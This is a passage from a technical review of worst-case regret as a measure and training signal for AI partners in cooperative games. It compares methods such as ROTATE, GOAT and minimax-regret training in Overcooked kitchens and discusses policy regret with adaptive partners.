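| ROTATE | 0.34 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.87 | 0.42 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
| CoMeDi | 0.27 / 0.86 | 0.37 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
| Minimax Return | 0.28 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.31 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
| PAIRED | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.89 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
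| Fictitious co-play | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.30 / 0.66 | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.55 |
| BRDiv | 0.19 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.50 |
| COLE | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.55 |
| **Rank correlation with proxy results: lowest share** | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| **Rank correlation with proxy results: average return** | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

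A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With only seven methods, the correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The worst case predicts the proxy ranking well in two kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, Minimax Return comes first and ROTATE second on both measures. In Forced Coordination, ROTATE comes first and Minimax Return last on both. The two rankings agree much less in the other three kitchens. In Counter Circuit, CoMeDi has the second-lowest worst case but ties for first on the proxy. In Coordination Ring, COLE ties for fifth on the worst case but comes second on the proxy, while PAIRED drops from second to fifth.

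Average return with the artificial partners predicts the proxy ranking better than worst-case regret does in all five kitchens. This favours averages for a developer who wants to know which policy will do best with a typical person. The result isn't surprising, though, because the proxy is a single partner and may be nothing like the artificial partner that produces each worst case.

A worst case should work better as a minimum than as a prediction. In 34 of the 35 comparisons, the share with the proxy is higher than the lowest share with the artificial partners. The exception is fictitious co-play in Cramped Room, where the proxy share is 0.24 and the lowest share with the artificial partners is 0.25. However, the proxy shares may be too high, because their reference is not the best achievable return. In Asymmetric Advantages, if the best achievable return were 15% above that reference,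 Minimax Return's proxy share would fall below its lowest share with the artificial partners.

### What an imitation of human play leaves out

Testing with a single proxy cannot reveal a policy's worst-case regret over people, even if the proxy imitates them perfectly. If the proxy behaves in each episode like a randomly chosen person from the recordings, the policy's regret with the proxy is at most its average regret with those people, by the earlier argument about random mixtures. For example, a policy with a regret of 200 with one person in ten and zero with the others would have a regret of at most 20 with the proxy.

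Building a separate proxy for each person would avoid this, but it takes a lot of data. For the food-gathering game, *JaxAHT* provides recordings of 1,299 games by 180 people, or about seven each.

Proxies trained by imitation can also make mistakes that people don't. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built proxies for human players of the card game Hanabi. Networks that only copied recorded play scored zero in 11% to 76% of games with copies of themselves. Further training by reinforcement learning cut this to less than 0.4%, and the improved proxies still played well with the networks that only copied people. A proxy's unhuman errors can lower U* and hide regret, or cause failures that would not happen with a person. The improved proxies could instead make too few mistakes, if the extra training also removed some that people do make.

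Wang and colleagues ranked five methods in *ZSC-Eval* by their results with real people in two kitchens, then compared that ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by best-response diversity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

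Self-play was the worst method in every ranking, which inflates the correlations. Even if the other four methods were in random order, the correlation would average 0.5. The proxy's 0.60 in Counter Circuit is therefore weak evidence, but the selected partners did clearly better than chance over the two kitchens. These rankings use overall scores, so they don't show whether the selected partners would also predict the worst result with a person.

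### Tests with real people

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings with artificial partners predict results with people. Studies that report the worst case over real participants are even harder to find. Researchers usually compare average scores. For example, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with each of three agents, and tested whether the agents' average team scores differed. It filtered out inactive participants, which is sensible when comparing averages, but a teammate who stops responding may be one of the worst cases in practice.

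Most participants play too few episodes for a worst case to be very informative. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played one episode with each of six methods, in one of two kitchens. Each method was represented by one of eight trained policies, picked at random. A low score could therefore come from the person, the training run or bad luck. The 40-person study by Chaudhary and colleagues has a similar design.

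Noise also inflates the highest measured regret more when each person plays only once. If the policy's true regret is the same with each of 36 people and single-episode results have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured regret will be about 42 points too high on average. A second session with the people who had the worst results would remove most of this error.

U* is an even bigger obstacle, because training a best response for 10 million steps would take 25,000 kitchen episodes with the same person. Researchers could instead use a reference score for each participant. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a planned study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. The analysis will compare the agents relative to each person's own baseline. The shortfall from such a baseline is not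 regret, but it would help distinguish a weak player from a poor match between player and agent.

Worst-case return needs no reference score. If participants are a random sample of future users, the chance that the next user's episode has a lower return than all *n* recorded ones is at most 1 in *n* + 1, or less than 3% with 36 people. This holds however noisy single episodes are, because the next user's episode is just as noisy. But volunteers who play a cooking game online may differ a lot from the surgeons or warehouse staff who will work with a robot, and then the bound may not hold.

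Results with artificial partners can also overstate how much difficulty people will have. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) found that the MEP method did especially well with people in Coordination Ring. Its policy always moved counterclockwise, which people could easily adapt to. MEP did worse with varied artificial partners that lacked human-level skill. A fixed partner that always moves clockwise would give this policy high regret, although a person would probably just change direction.

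## Whether training against worst-case regret produces better partners

Researchers can use worst-case regret to evaluate a finished policy, and also to choose which partners a policy practises with during training. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate every regret exactly, choosing partners this way produced the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. In larger games, researchers have to estimate regret, and choosing the partners that give the lowest returns instead sometimes works as well or better.

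### Moving practice towards the worst partners

Villin and colleagues use gradient descent-ascent, an algorithm based on the game in which a developer chooses a policy and Nature chooses the partner distribution. The two sides take turns making small changes to their choices.

1. Start with a random policy and make every scenario equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current probabilities and run the policy in them.
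3. Subtract each return from the estimate of U* for that scenario to get the regret.
4. Raise the probability of each scenario in proportion to its regret, then adjust all the probabilities so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
5. Update the policy to increase its mean return over the batch.
6. Go back to step 2.

A second version trains for worst-case return. It skips step 3, and in step 4 it lowers each probability in proportion to the return. Step 5 is the same in both versions, because raising the mean return lowers the mean regret by the same amount. The two versions therefore differ only in which partners the policy trains with.

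The invented policy X is an example of how large this difference can be. In this example, its three partners start out equally likely and the step size is 0.01.

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret of X | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| Probability after one step of regret training | 14% | 64% | 22% |
| Return of X | 100 | 50 | 12 |
| Probability after one step of worst-case-return training | 0% | 31% | 69% |

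Regret training adds 0, 0.5 and 0.08 to the three probabilities, then subtracts 0.193 from each so that they add up to 1 again. Most practice is now with partner 2, with whom X loses half of the possible points. Worst-case-return training favours partner 3, although X already earns 12 of the 20 points available with that partner.

The second version also drops partner 1. The policy could then get worse at playing with that partner, and the algorithm would not detect it because it would never measure that return again. Something similar happened in the prisoner's dilemma, where the maximin policy stopped meeting cooperative partners. In the kitchen, Villin and colleagues therefore pick a scenario uniformly at random 5% of the time. With eleven scenarios, each one still comes up at least once every 220 draws on average.

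In self-play, the algorithm treats a slightly older copy of the policy as a fixed partner. This approximates the single-agent problem for which Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the method converges. Their proof covers a simpler kind of policy than the neural networks used in the kitchen, so it gives a reason to try the method there but doesn't guarantee convergence.

The policy and the mix of training partners can also keep changing in response to each other. In the two-object task, when the policy favours the first object, the partner who always takes that object becomes more common. The policy then shifts towards the second object, and the other partner becomes more common. The published algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from the whole training run, so the result does not depend on where in this cycle training stops.

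### The kitchen experiment

Villin and colleagues compared five training methods in the Cramped and Circuit kitchens. Each method had 40 million steps to train a policy with memory and could use the same ten training partners. They ran each method three times from different random starting points, then tested the policies with ten held-out partners and in the ready-made Melting Pot scenarios. The table gives worst-case regret, combined over the two kitchens, with standard errors across the three runs.

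| Training method | Training partners | Test partners | Melting Pot scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret | **230.7 ± 28.2** | **248.2 ± 28.4** | 187.1 ± 13.0 |
| Maximin (worst-case return) | 266.0 ± 7.9 | 266.4 ± 10.1 | **118.0 ± 7.1** |
| Best response to population | 357.6 ± 16.1 | 327.1 ± 14.0 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |
| Self-play | 460.8 ± 21.7 | 367.5 ± 11.6 | 293.4 ± 14.5 |
| Fictitious play | 483.5 ± 16.1 | 369.7 ± 19.7 | 294.8 ± 10.7 |
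| Random actions | 505.4 | 445.0 | 307.3 |

Regret training has the lowest worst-case regret with the test partners, but it beats worst-case-return training by only 18 points, about the value of one soup. The standard error of that difference is about 30 points, so the experiment does not show which of the two methods is better with these partners.

Compared with the best response to the population, which met every scenario equally often, regret training cut worst-case regret by 79 points and worst-case-return training cut it by 61. The 61-point improvement is better established, because the three runs of worst-case-return training gave much more similar results than the runs of regret training did.

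In the Melting Pot scenarios, worst-case-return training leads by 69 points. This lead equals about three and a half soups per episode and is more than four times its standard error. Some partners in these scenarios do nothing, so a policy that practised mostly where returns were low may have been better prepared to do all the work.

The order of the top two methods therefore depends on the test partners. The standard errors do not reflect this uncertainty, because all three runs used the same groups of partners. Even the lowest figure with the test partners, 248.2, means the policies and their worst partner deliver about 12 fewer soups than possible.

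The returns favour worst-case-return training more consistently.

| Training method | Training: average | Training: worst case | Test: average | Test: worst case | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Maximin (worst-case return) | **266.9** | **225.3** | **195.7** | **66.0** | **273.8** | **224.9** |
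| Best response to population | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Random actions | 42.8 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 |

The most surprising figure is the 209.7 in the first column. The best response to the population trains for exactly this average, so with enough training it should have the highest value in the column, but it finished 57 points behind a method with a different objective. The comparison therefore shows how much each method learned in 40 million steps, and may be weak evidence of which policy each would eventually reach.

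### Why low returns were a good guide in the kitchen

Villin and colleagues suggest that the two worst-case methods benefit from a curriculum effect, in which training shifts to the scenarios the policy handles badly, speeding up learning and leading the policy to try different behaviors. Their learning curves support this explanation. In the Circuit kitchen, the policy trained on all scenarios equally often still had a return close to zero in at least one training scenario, while the policies trained with the worst-case methods kept improving.

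A curriculum effect explains why both methods beat equal practice, but not why focusing on low returns worked better than focusing on high regret. Villin and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because their estimates of U* were too rough.

Errors in estimating U* do more damage in training than in a test, because they can deprive the policy of the practice it needs to fix a weakness. Suppose the policy earns 100 with a difficult partner, for whom U* is estimated at 150 but is really 300. It earns 170 with an easier partner, for whom U* is correctly estimated at 250. The measured regrets are 50 and 80, so regret training shifts practice to the easier partner, even though the true regret with the difficult one is 200. Training on worst-case return would choose the difficult partner, because the policy earns less with that partner.

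In the prisoner's dilemma, where U* was exact, regret training produced the lowest worst-case regret. This is consistent with the explanation, but that game is also much easier to learn. Villin and colleagues did not repeat the kitchen experiment with better estimates of U*, which would test the explanation directly. Regret training did best with the training partners, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the score relies on the same kind of rough estimate as the training.

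Low returns also had an advantage here because all ten training partners had learned to cook, so a low return usually meant that the policy could do better. A low return with a partner who blocks the serving hatch would not imply that.

### When an approximation of regret picks easy partners

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) also found that choosing training situations by low return worked better than choosing them by approximate regret. The policies trained in 6,000 generated kitchens with earlier versions of themselves as partners, and the training program used one of the two measures to choose combinations of kitchen and partner. In five new kitchens, policies trained using low return did better when paired with a program that imitates people. This was true of both the paper's own method and an older one, Robust PLR.

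They also ran a study with 20 people, in which their return-based method beat three rivals in four of the five kitchens. Two of the rivals used approximate regret and the third chose kitchens at random. In the hardest kitchen, the return-based method had no advantage.

When both players receive the same reward, any improvement in coordination that earns the team a point also lowers true regret by a point. For true regret, it is therefore hard to accept the argument by You et al. that regret is the wrong guide for cooperation because it does not reflect coordination.

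The approximation of regret is a more likely cause. Their regret-based methods used a score called positive value loss, which measures how far an episode's rewards exceeded the network's own predictions. Calculating it takes little compute because it doesn't require a best response, but it can be large when the true regret is small. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that such approximations track how often an agent succeeds rather than its regret. Methods that rely on them therefore tend to choose tasks that the agent can already do.

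The same thing seems to have happened in the generated kitchens. You et al. sorted the kitchens by difficulty and tracked which ones each method kept for further practice. The share of easy kitchens grew over time under a regret-based method called MAESTRO, while the share of very hard ones grew under the return-based method. When policies from different methods were paired, those trained with the two regret-based methods did worse than those trained on randomly chosen kitchens.

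The setup used by You and colleagues also protected the return-based method from impossible tasks. A path-finding program rejected any kitchen where the cooks could not reach the equipment, and the partners were earlier versions of a policy that was learning to cook. Even so, they report that choosing by low return sometimes produced combinations of kitchen and partner that were too hard to learn from.

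### Creating new partners

In Villin and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm could only change how often the policy met each of ten existing partners. Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, creates a new partner in every round and rewards it for the policy's regret and for its own competence. The policy then trains with the new partner and all earlier ones.

The store matters because a policy can forget old conventions while it learns new ones. Without it, the policy and the partner generator could each keep returning to old behavior that the other no longer handles well. When Wang and colleagues removed the store, results with new partners got worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

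They compared ROTATE with six other methods in the five classic kitchens and the food-gathering game. Each method had the same total number of training steps, and they tuned the settings of all of them. Two of the six also create partners in response to the policy's weaknesses:

- **Minimax Return** follows the same rounds as ROTATE, but trains each new partner to make the policy's return as low as possible.
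- **PAIRED** trains the policy, a partner that raises its regret, and that partner's best response all at the same time.

The other four are fictitious co-play, BRDiv, CoMeDi and COLE. BRDiv and CoMeDi search for partners that play well with their own teammates but badly with others. COLE uses game theory to keep adding partners.

ROTATE had the highest mean normalised return in five of the six tasks. CoMeDi, the strongest of the other methods overall, came close to ROTATE in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, mainly by doing very well with test partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, while ROTATE did well with a wider range of partners.

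Minimax Return did best in Asymmetric Advantages. Each cook has their own half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup, and the two share only the pots on the counter between them. A partner that tries to lower the return can't do much damage, so the policy still learns to work productively. Minimax Return did worst in Forced Coordination and the food-gathering game, where a team needs to coordinate to score at all.

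This is fairly direct evidence about the two training signals, because Minimax Return otherwise follows the same procedure as ROTATE. However, ROTATE also rewards partners for competence, so part of its advantage could come from that reward instead of from regret.

PAIRED uses regret but did relatively poorly, which shows that regret is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. PAIRED measures regret only from the start of an episode, which can encourage sabotage, and training all three agents together may prevent varied conventions from developing.

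Minimax Return and the worst-case-return training of Villin and colleagues both search for partners that yield low returns. Minimax Return came last in two tasks, while Villin and colleagues' method was often the best in the kitchens where it was tested. This is probably because Minimax Return can create a partner with whom nobody can succeed, whereas Villin and colleagues' method has to choose from partners who can cook.

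### Searching a model of partners

The GOAT method of Chaudhary and colleagues falls between these two approaches. It can produce partners that nobody has trained individually, but only ones that its frozen generative model can generate. The model, trained on 100,000 recorded games, compresses a way of playing into 16 numbers and can turn other sets of 16 numbers into new partners.

During training, a second network searches for numbers that produce a difficult partner. Each candidate partner plays once with a copy of itself and once with the policy. The search network's reward is the candidate's return with its copy minus its return with the policy, while the policy trains to raise the return they get together.

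Chaudhary and colleagues call this difference regret, but it uses the partner's self-play return in place of U*. This takes much less compute than training a best response, but it can miss specialised partners. For example, the scripted cook in Counter Circuit that only plates and delivers soup can help a team earn at least 90 points, but two copies of it would earn nothing because neither would fill a pot. The difference could therefore never be above zero, so the search would not favour this cook even if the policy cooperated badly with it.

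Chaudhary and colleagues compared their regret signal with plain return minimisation, using the same frozen model for both. They ran the test in Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes and have to agree on a recipe. The policy trained on regret did better when paired with a program that imitates people.

The search for low returns settled on a single group of poor partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The search for high regret kept shifting to different kinds of partners, apparently because each kind stopped being difficult once the policy had learned to work with it.

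Excluding saboteurs was therefore not enough to make low returns a good guide for choosing training partners. The model could still produce useless partners, and practice with them teaches a policy to cook alone but not to agree on a recipe. However, Chaudhary and colleagues made this comparison in only one kitchen and with one kind of test partner, so it does not overturn the opposite result that Villin and colleagues found in their kitchens.

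Forty recruited participants also played with GOAT and five other methods. One of these, GAMMA, draws partners at random from the same kind of generative model that GOAT searches, so comparing the two shows how much the search contributes. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best previous method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from GAMMA's or MEP's, possibly because all three were close to the best possible score.

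The 38% lead is more informative than its statistical significance. The published p-values go as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausible for 40 people who each played one round with each method. The analysis probably treated many related measurements from the same game as independent. The study also left out the version trained on low returns, so it supports searching for difficult partners but does not show that regret is the best way to find them.

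### Choosing partners by how much the results vary

RACCOON, a method Hannah Erlebach and Jonathan Cook presented in 2024, also uses regret. According to Wang and colleagues, it learns from the policy's regret how often to draw each training partner. It selects these partners from an existing population, so it is closer to the algorithm of Villin and colleagues than to ROTATE.

Unsupervised Partner Design also keeps choosing new partners to suit the policy's current ability, but it does not use regret. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) create each partner by mixing the current policy with random behavior. The share of random behavior ranges from 0 to 100%, and some partners have a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left. The policy plays ten episodes with each candidate, and the method keeps the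 candidates with whom the returns vary most.

Learnability scores tasks that end in success or failure as p(1 − p). The variance extends this score to tasks with a range of returns, and calculating it requires neither a best response nor a separate population of partners.

Variance and regret can differ widely, however. Suppose a policy earns 100 in every episode with a partner, while a best response would earn 200. The variance is zero, so the method would ignore this partner despite a regret of 100. Variance, like learnability, can also be high when a policy can only guess.

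The methods differ both in the signal they use and in the partners it can select.

| Method | Source of partners | What makes a partner more likely to be chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret (Villin and colleagues) | Fixed list | Estimated U* minus the policy's return |
| Maximin (Villin and colleagues) | Fixed list | Low return |
| Return-based curriculum (You and colleagues) | Earlier versions of the policy | Low return |
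| ROTATE (Wang and colleagues) | New partner trained each round | Regret plus a reward for competence |
| GOAT (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Frozen generative model | Partner's return with itself minus its return with the policy |
| RACCOON | Existing population | Regret |
| Unsupervised Partner Design (Ruhdorfer and colleagues) | Mixtures of the policy and random behavior | Variance of returns |

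Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested their method in the five classic kitchens with four to nine new partners in each, including scripted cooks and partners that never moved. The method's average return was 94.4, compared with 76.8 for E3T, which also mixes the policy with random behavior but keeps the proportion fixed. MEP scored 67.8 and fictitious co-play 45.2.

Most of the lead over E3T came from how the method generates partners. A version that used the same partner generator but ignored variance still scored 90.0. The remaining 4.4 points are smaller than the standard deviations reported for the two versions (8.1 and 11.0), so choosing partners by variance may have contributed little, and it seems to have mattered less than having more varied partners to choose from.

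The paper also tested three other selection rules, and most reasonable ones gave similar results. None used regret or low return, so the experiment does not show that variance is a better signal than either. In a study with 12 people, the method earned significantly more than self-play, MEP and E3T, but the study did not include the version that ignored variance.

### Why a good score can be a poor training signal

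It is worth calculating regret carefully for a test because the developer needs the number only once for each policy and partner. A training signal has to guide thousands of small updates, often before the policy can do much. For training, a signal that takes less compute can work better if it pairs the policy with partners it can learn from, even if nobody would use it to judge the final result.

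In the Melting Pot scenarios, the policy trained to maximize worst-case return had the lowest worst-case regret of all those tested, so it ranked as the most robust by that measure even though its training never used regret. Its success is therefore no argument against measuring worst-case regret.

A developer can train several policies with different signals and choose the one with the lowest worst-case regret on partners that none of them met in training. The chosen policy's regret may be low partly by chance, so the developer should measure it again with a second group of unfamiliar partners.

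## Partners that learn or change

Worst-case regret covers partners who react to the tested policy, provided they react within one episode. A partner's policy can use everything seen so far, so a partner that returns favours, holds a grudge or even runs a learning algorithm during an episode still counts as fixed. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma of Villin and colleagues, for example, the regret of 6 for always defecting with tit-for-tat includes everything lost through the early defection.

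The usual test of worst-case regret starts every episode with the same partner policy, whatever happened in earlier episodes. It therefore misses effects that carry over from one episode to the next, such as a partner's grudge. People don't reset between episodes, and staff who share a warehouse with a robot for months will change how they work around it.

### A grudge that outlasts the episode

Suppose a player plays ten episodes of the three-round game with the same partner. The partner cooperates through the end of the episode in which the player first defects, then defects in every later episode.

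In a one-episode test, defecting earns 15 points and cooperating earns 12. Over ten episodes, always defecting earns 15 in the first and 3 in each of the other nine, a total of 42, while always cooperating earns 120. The best plan is to cooperate for nine episodes and defect in the last, which earns 123.

External regret is the usual name for the online-learning regret defined earlier, which takes the partner's actual moves as given. Policy regret instead uses the moves that the partner would have made if the player had chosen a single action a from the start, written bₜ(a). If aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actual actions in round t and u is the player's reward, then

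Policy regret = max over a of [u(a, b₁(a)) + … + u(a, b_T(a))] − [u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T)]

Replacing each bₜ(a) with the actual move bₜ gives external regret.

| Behavior over ten episodes | Return | External regret | Policy regret | U* for all ten episodes minus return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | 42 | 0 | 78 | 81 |
| Always cooperates | 120 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperates, then defects in the last episode | 123 | 27 | −3 | 0 |

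The player who ruined the relationship ranks first by external regret but last by policy regret. Policy regret can be negative because its benchmark is a single repeated action.

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that an algorithm can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. The defector does this, since no action earns more than 1 point a round once the partner has turned hostile.

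No algorithm can keep policy regret low with every partner, because a partner may keep reacting to the player's first move forever. Low policy regret is possible if the partner remembers only the last *m* rounds. The player can then repeat each action for a long block of rounds and judge it by its average result. Earlier behavior affects only the first *m* rounds of the block, so it has little effect on that average. With a suitable algorithm, total policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

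In the ten-episode game, a player who defects once at the start earns far more if the partner has a short memory. A player who defects in the first episode and cooperates afterwards earns only 15 points in total with the unforgiving partner. With a partner who remembers only the previous episode, the same player earns 15, then 0, then 12 in each of the other eight episodes, for a total of 111. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies partners with limited memory, whose policy in each episode depends on the learner's last *m* policies. Its benchmark is the best fixed policy, scored against the partner behavior that this policy would eventually bring about.

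But low policy regret does not guarantee cooperation. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that two players who both use suitably stable algorithms with low external regret also have low policy regret. In the prisoner's dilemma, such players end up defecting. Their policy regret stays low because the benchmark in this version changes only a player's last few actions, and the other player's algorithm changes too slowly for a few rounds of cooperation to affect it much.

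### No algorithm cooperates with every forgiving partner

A forgiving partner can still be impossible to learn about if there is no limit on how long it takes to forgive. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves this for a player, Alice, who repeats a simple game with Bob indefinitely. Alice knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy. Her adaptive regret is the long-run average payoff she would have earned by following the best of several fixed strategies from the start, minus the long-run average she actually earned.

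Loftin and Oliehoek assume that Bob is open-ended, meaning that if Alice permanently commits to one of the fixed strategies, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had always followed it, whatever happened before. Earlier algorithms could guarantee low adaptive regret only under the stronger assumption that a trial period of limited or slowly growing length is enough to judge each strategy.

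That stronger assumption excludes some ordinary learners, such as fictitious play in its original form, which chooses the best response to how often the other player has taken each action. This differs from the training method of the same name described earlier. If Alice has chosen one action for 1,000 rounds and then switches to another, a Bob who learns this way may need another 1,000 rounds before he follows her.

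The proof uses a game with N actions in which Alice earns 1 if she and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Bob's strategy depends on how Alice learns:

- **Alice eventually settles on one action.** Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he coordinates on only one action, the one she was least likely to settle on. Her regret is at least (N − 2)/N, less an amount that Bob can make as small as he likes.
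- **Alice never stops switching.** Each time she tries an action, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with it. He plays at random for that long and would match her only if she stayed longer. Any action would have earned 1 in the long run, but she almost always sees random play. Her regret is at least (N − 1)/N, again less an arbitrarily small amount.

Even if an algorithm decides at random whether Alice settles, Bob can choose between the two strategies to keep her regret at or above about ½ × [(N − 2)/N]². With ten actions, that is 0.32 per round, where the most anyone can earn is 1. If a test counted every open-ended partner, no policy could have a lower worst-case regret than this, however well it handled the partners it was likely to meet.

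Each of these Bobs is built to defeat one particular algorithm, using full knowledge of how that algorithm works. For algorithms that leave settling to chance, a computer may not even be able to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with all computable open-ended partners.

The paper suggests assuming that Bob adapts for a reason. Under computational rationality, he uses the simplest strategy among those that do best given his beliefs about Alice. Under a cognitive hierarchy, some players never adapt, others adapt to those players, and so on up to a fixed level. Either assumption could rule out the Bobs used in the proof while still allowing partners who learn, but the paper provides no algorithm with a guarantee under either one.

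### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, keep the partner's reactions in the benchmark but allow more varied alternatives than a single repeated action. If φ stands for the partner's strategies, which may themselves change from round to round, their measure is

Repeated Policy Regret = max over π′ in C of U(π′, φ) − U(π, φ)

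C is the set of permitted alternative policies, which can respond to past play and change over time. If C contained every possible policy, this would be the ordinary regret from earlier sections, with the whole relationship treated as one episode.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. With the payoffs that Liu and colleagues use, defecting against those cooperative moves would have gained 0.4 a round, so external regret grows without limit. Repeated Policy Regret never exceeds 0.4, because a player gains by defecting only in the last round.

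The restrictions on C are necessary. Suppose a player guesses which way up a coin lies, and each round the opponent picks the side that the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time on average. An unrestricted alternative could happen to contain the right guess for every round, so regret would grow by at least half a point a round. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the player does, unless the alternatives change slowly and neither they nor the opponent has perfect memory.

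They then give three methods with guarantees:

- The most general one assumes a solver for a hard optimisation problem and may be too slow to use.
- A faster method controls only a local version of the measure, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time.
- For opponents who change slowly, a further method can bring the full measure below any chosen level per round. Halving that level takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds for the same total amount of change.

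The local method allows partners to adapt very little. In a two-player game, a partner who cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate between about 44% and 56% of the time after any other. Tit-for-tat fails this condition by a wide margin. The method for slowly changing opponents is less strict. It requires the opponent to have a limited memory and to take every action with some minimum probability, so a tit-for-tat player that occasionally acts at random would qualify.

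Liu and colleagues tested the local method on Stag Hunt, in which two players earn 1.0 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. They found that the method helped players reach the better outcome over 10,000 random starts. However, both players used the same method, so the experiment does not test cooperation with an unfamiliar partner.

### Measuring the partner's shortfall

All these measures count only the tested player's rewards. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, propose altruistic regret, which counts the partner's:

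Altruistic regret = T × v − the partner's total reward over T rounds

The reference value v comes from the game's Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Loftin and colleagues discard any equilibrium if another gives both players a higher payoff, then set v to the partner's lowest payoff among the remaining equilibria.

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, which pays 1. The reference total is therefore 3.

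| Tested policy | Partner | Own regret | Partner's return | Altruistic regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 3 | 15 | −12 |
| Always defects | Copy of itself | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Altruistic regret detects the exploitation in the top row, where ordinary regret is zero, but it misses the failure in the bottom row because the reference is no better than mutual defection. A developer who worries about both kinds of failure needs to measure both kinds of regret.

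Ordinary regret and altruistic regret can also differ when the players share every reward. If a cook blocks the serving hatch, every policy has zero ordinary regret, but altruistic regret, the cook's own shortfall from what a good team would earn, is as large as it can be. Altruistic regret therefore doesn't distinguish a weak partner from a poor policy, as ordinary regret does.

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies worst-case regret to AI assistants. In its hypothetical example, an assistant keeps dividing a software team's work unfairly. The staff stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant never asks about them, and the team lead eventually stops using the assistant. Recorded conversations between people may contain nothing like this, so an assistant trained to imitate those conversations might not learn how to respond.

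The solution assumes that people in the group keep their own external regret low with any partner and already cooperate well with one another. The assistant imitates a member of the group just long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that a partner who responds sensibly does nearly as well as they would with a member of the group. The bound on the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase rather than the length of the whole relationship. Some recordings are still needed because members of a group may begin with an arbitrary handshake that no outsider could guess.

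### What a test with learning partners needs

To report worst-case regret with partners who learn, a tester can treat the whole relationship as one long episode. Let U_K(π, ℓ) be the policy's total return over K episodes with a partner who follows learning rule ℓ. Then

R_K(π, ℓ) = max over π′ of U_K(π′, ℓ) − U_K(π, ℓ)

and worst-case regret is the largest R_K over a stated set of learning rules. The tested policy's training has still finished, but the tester has to decide whether its memory carries over between episodes. A policy that forgets cannot recognise a partner it has already offended, and its regret will include the cost of forgetting.

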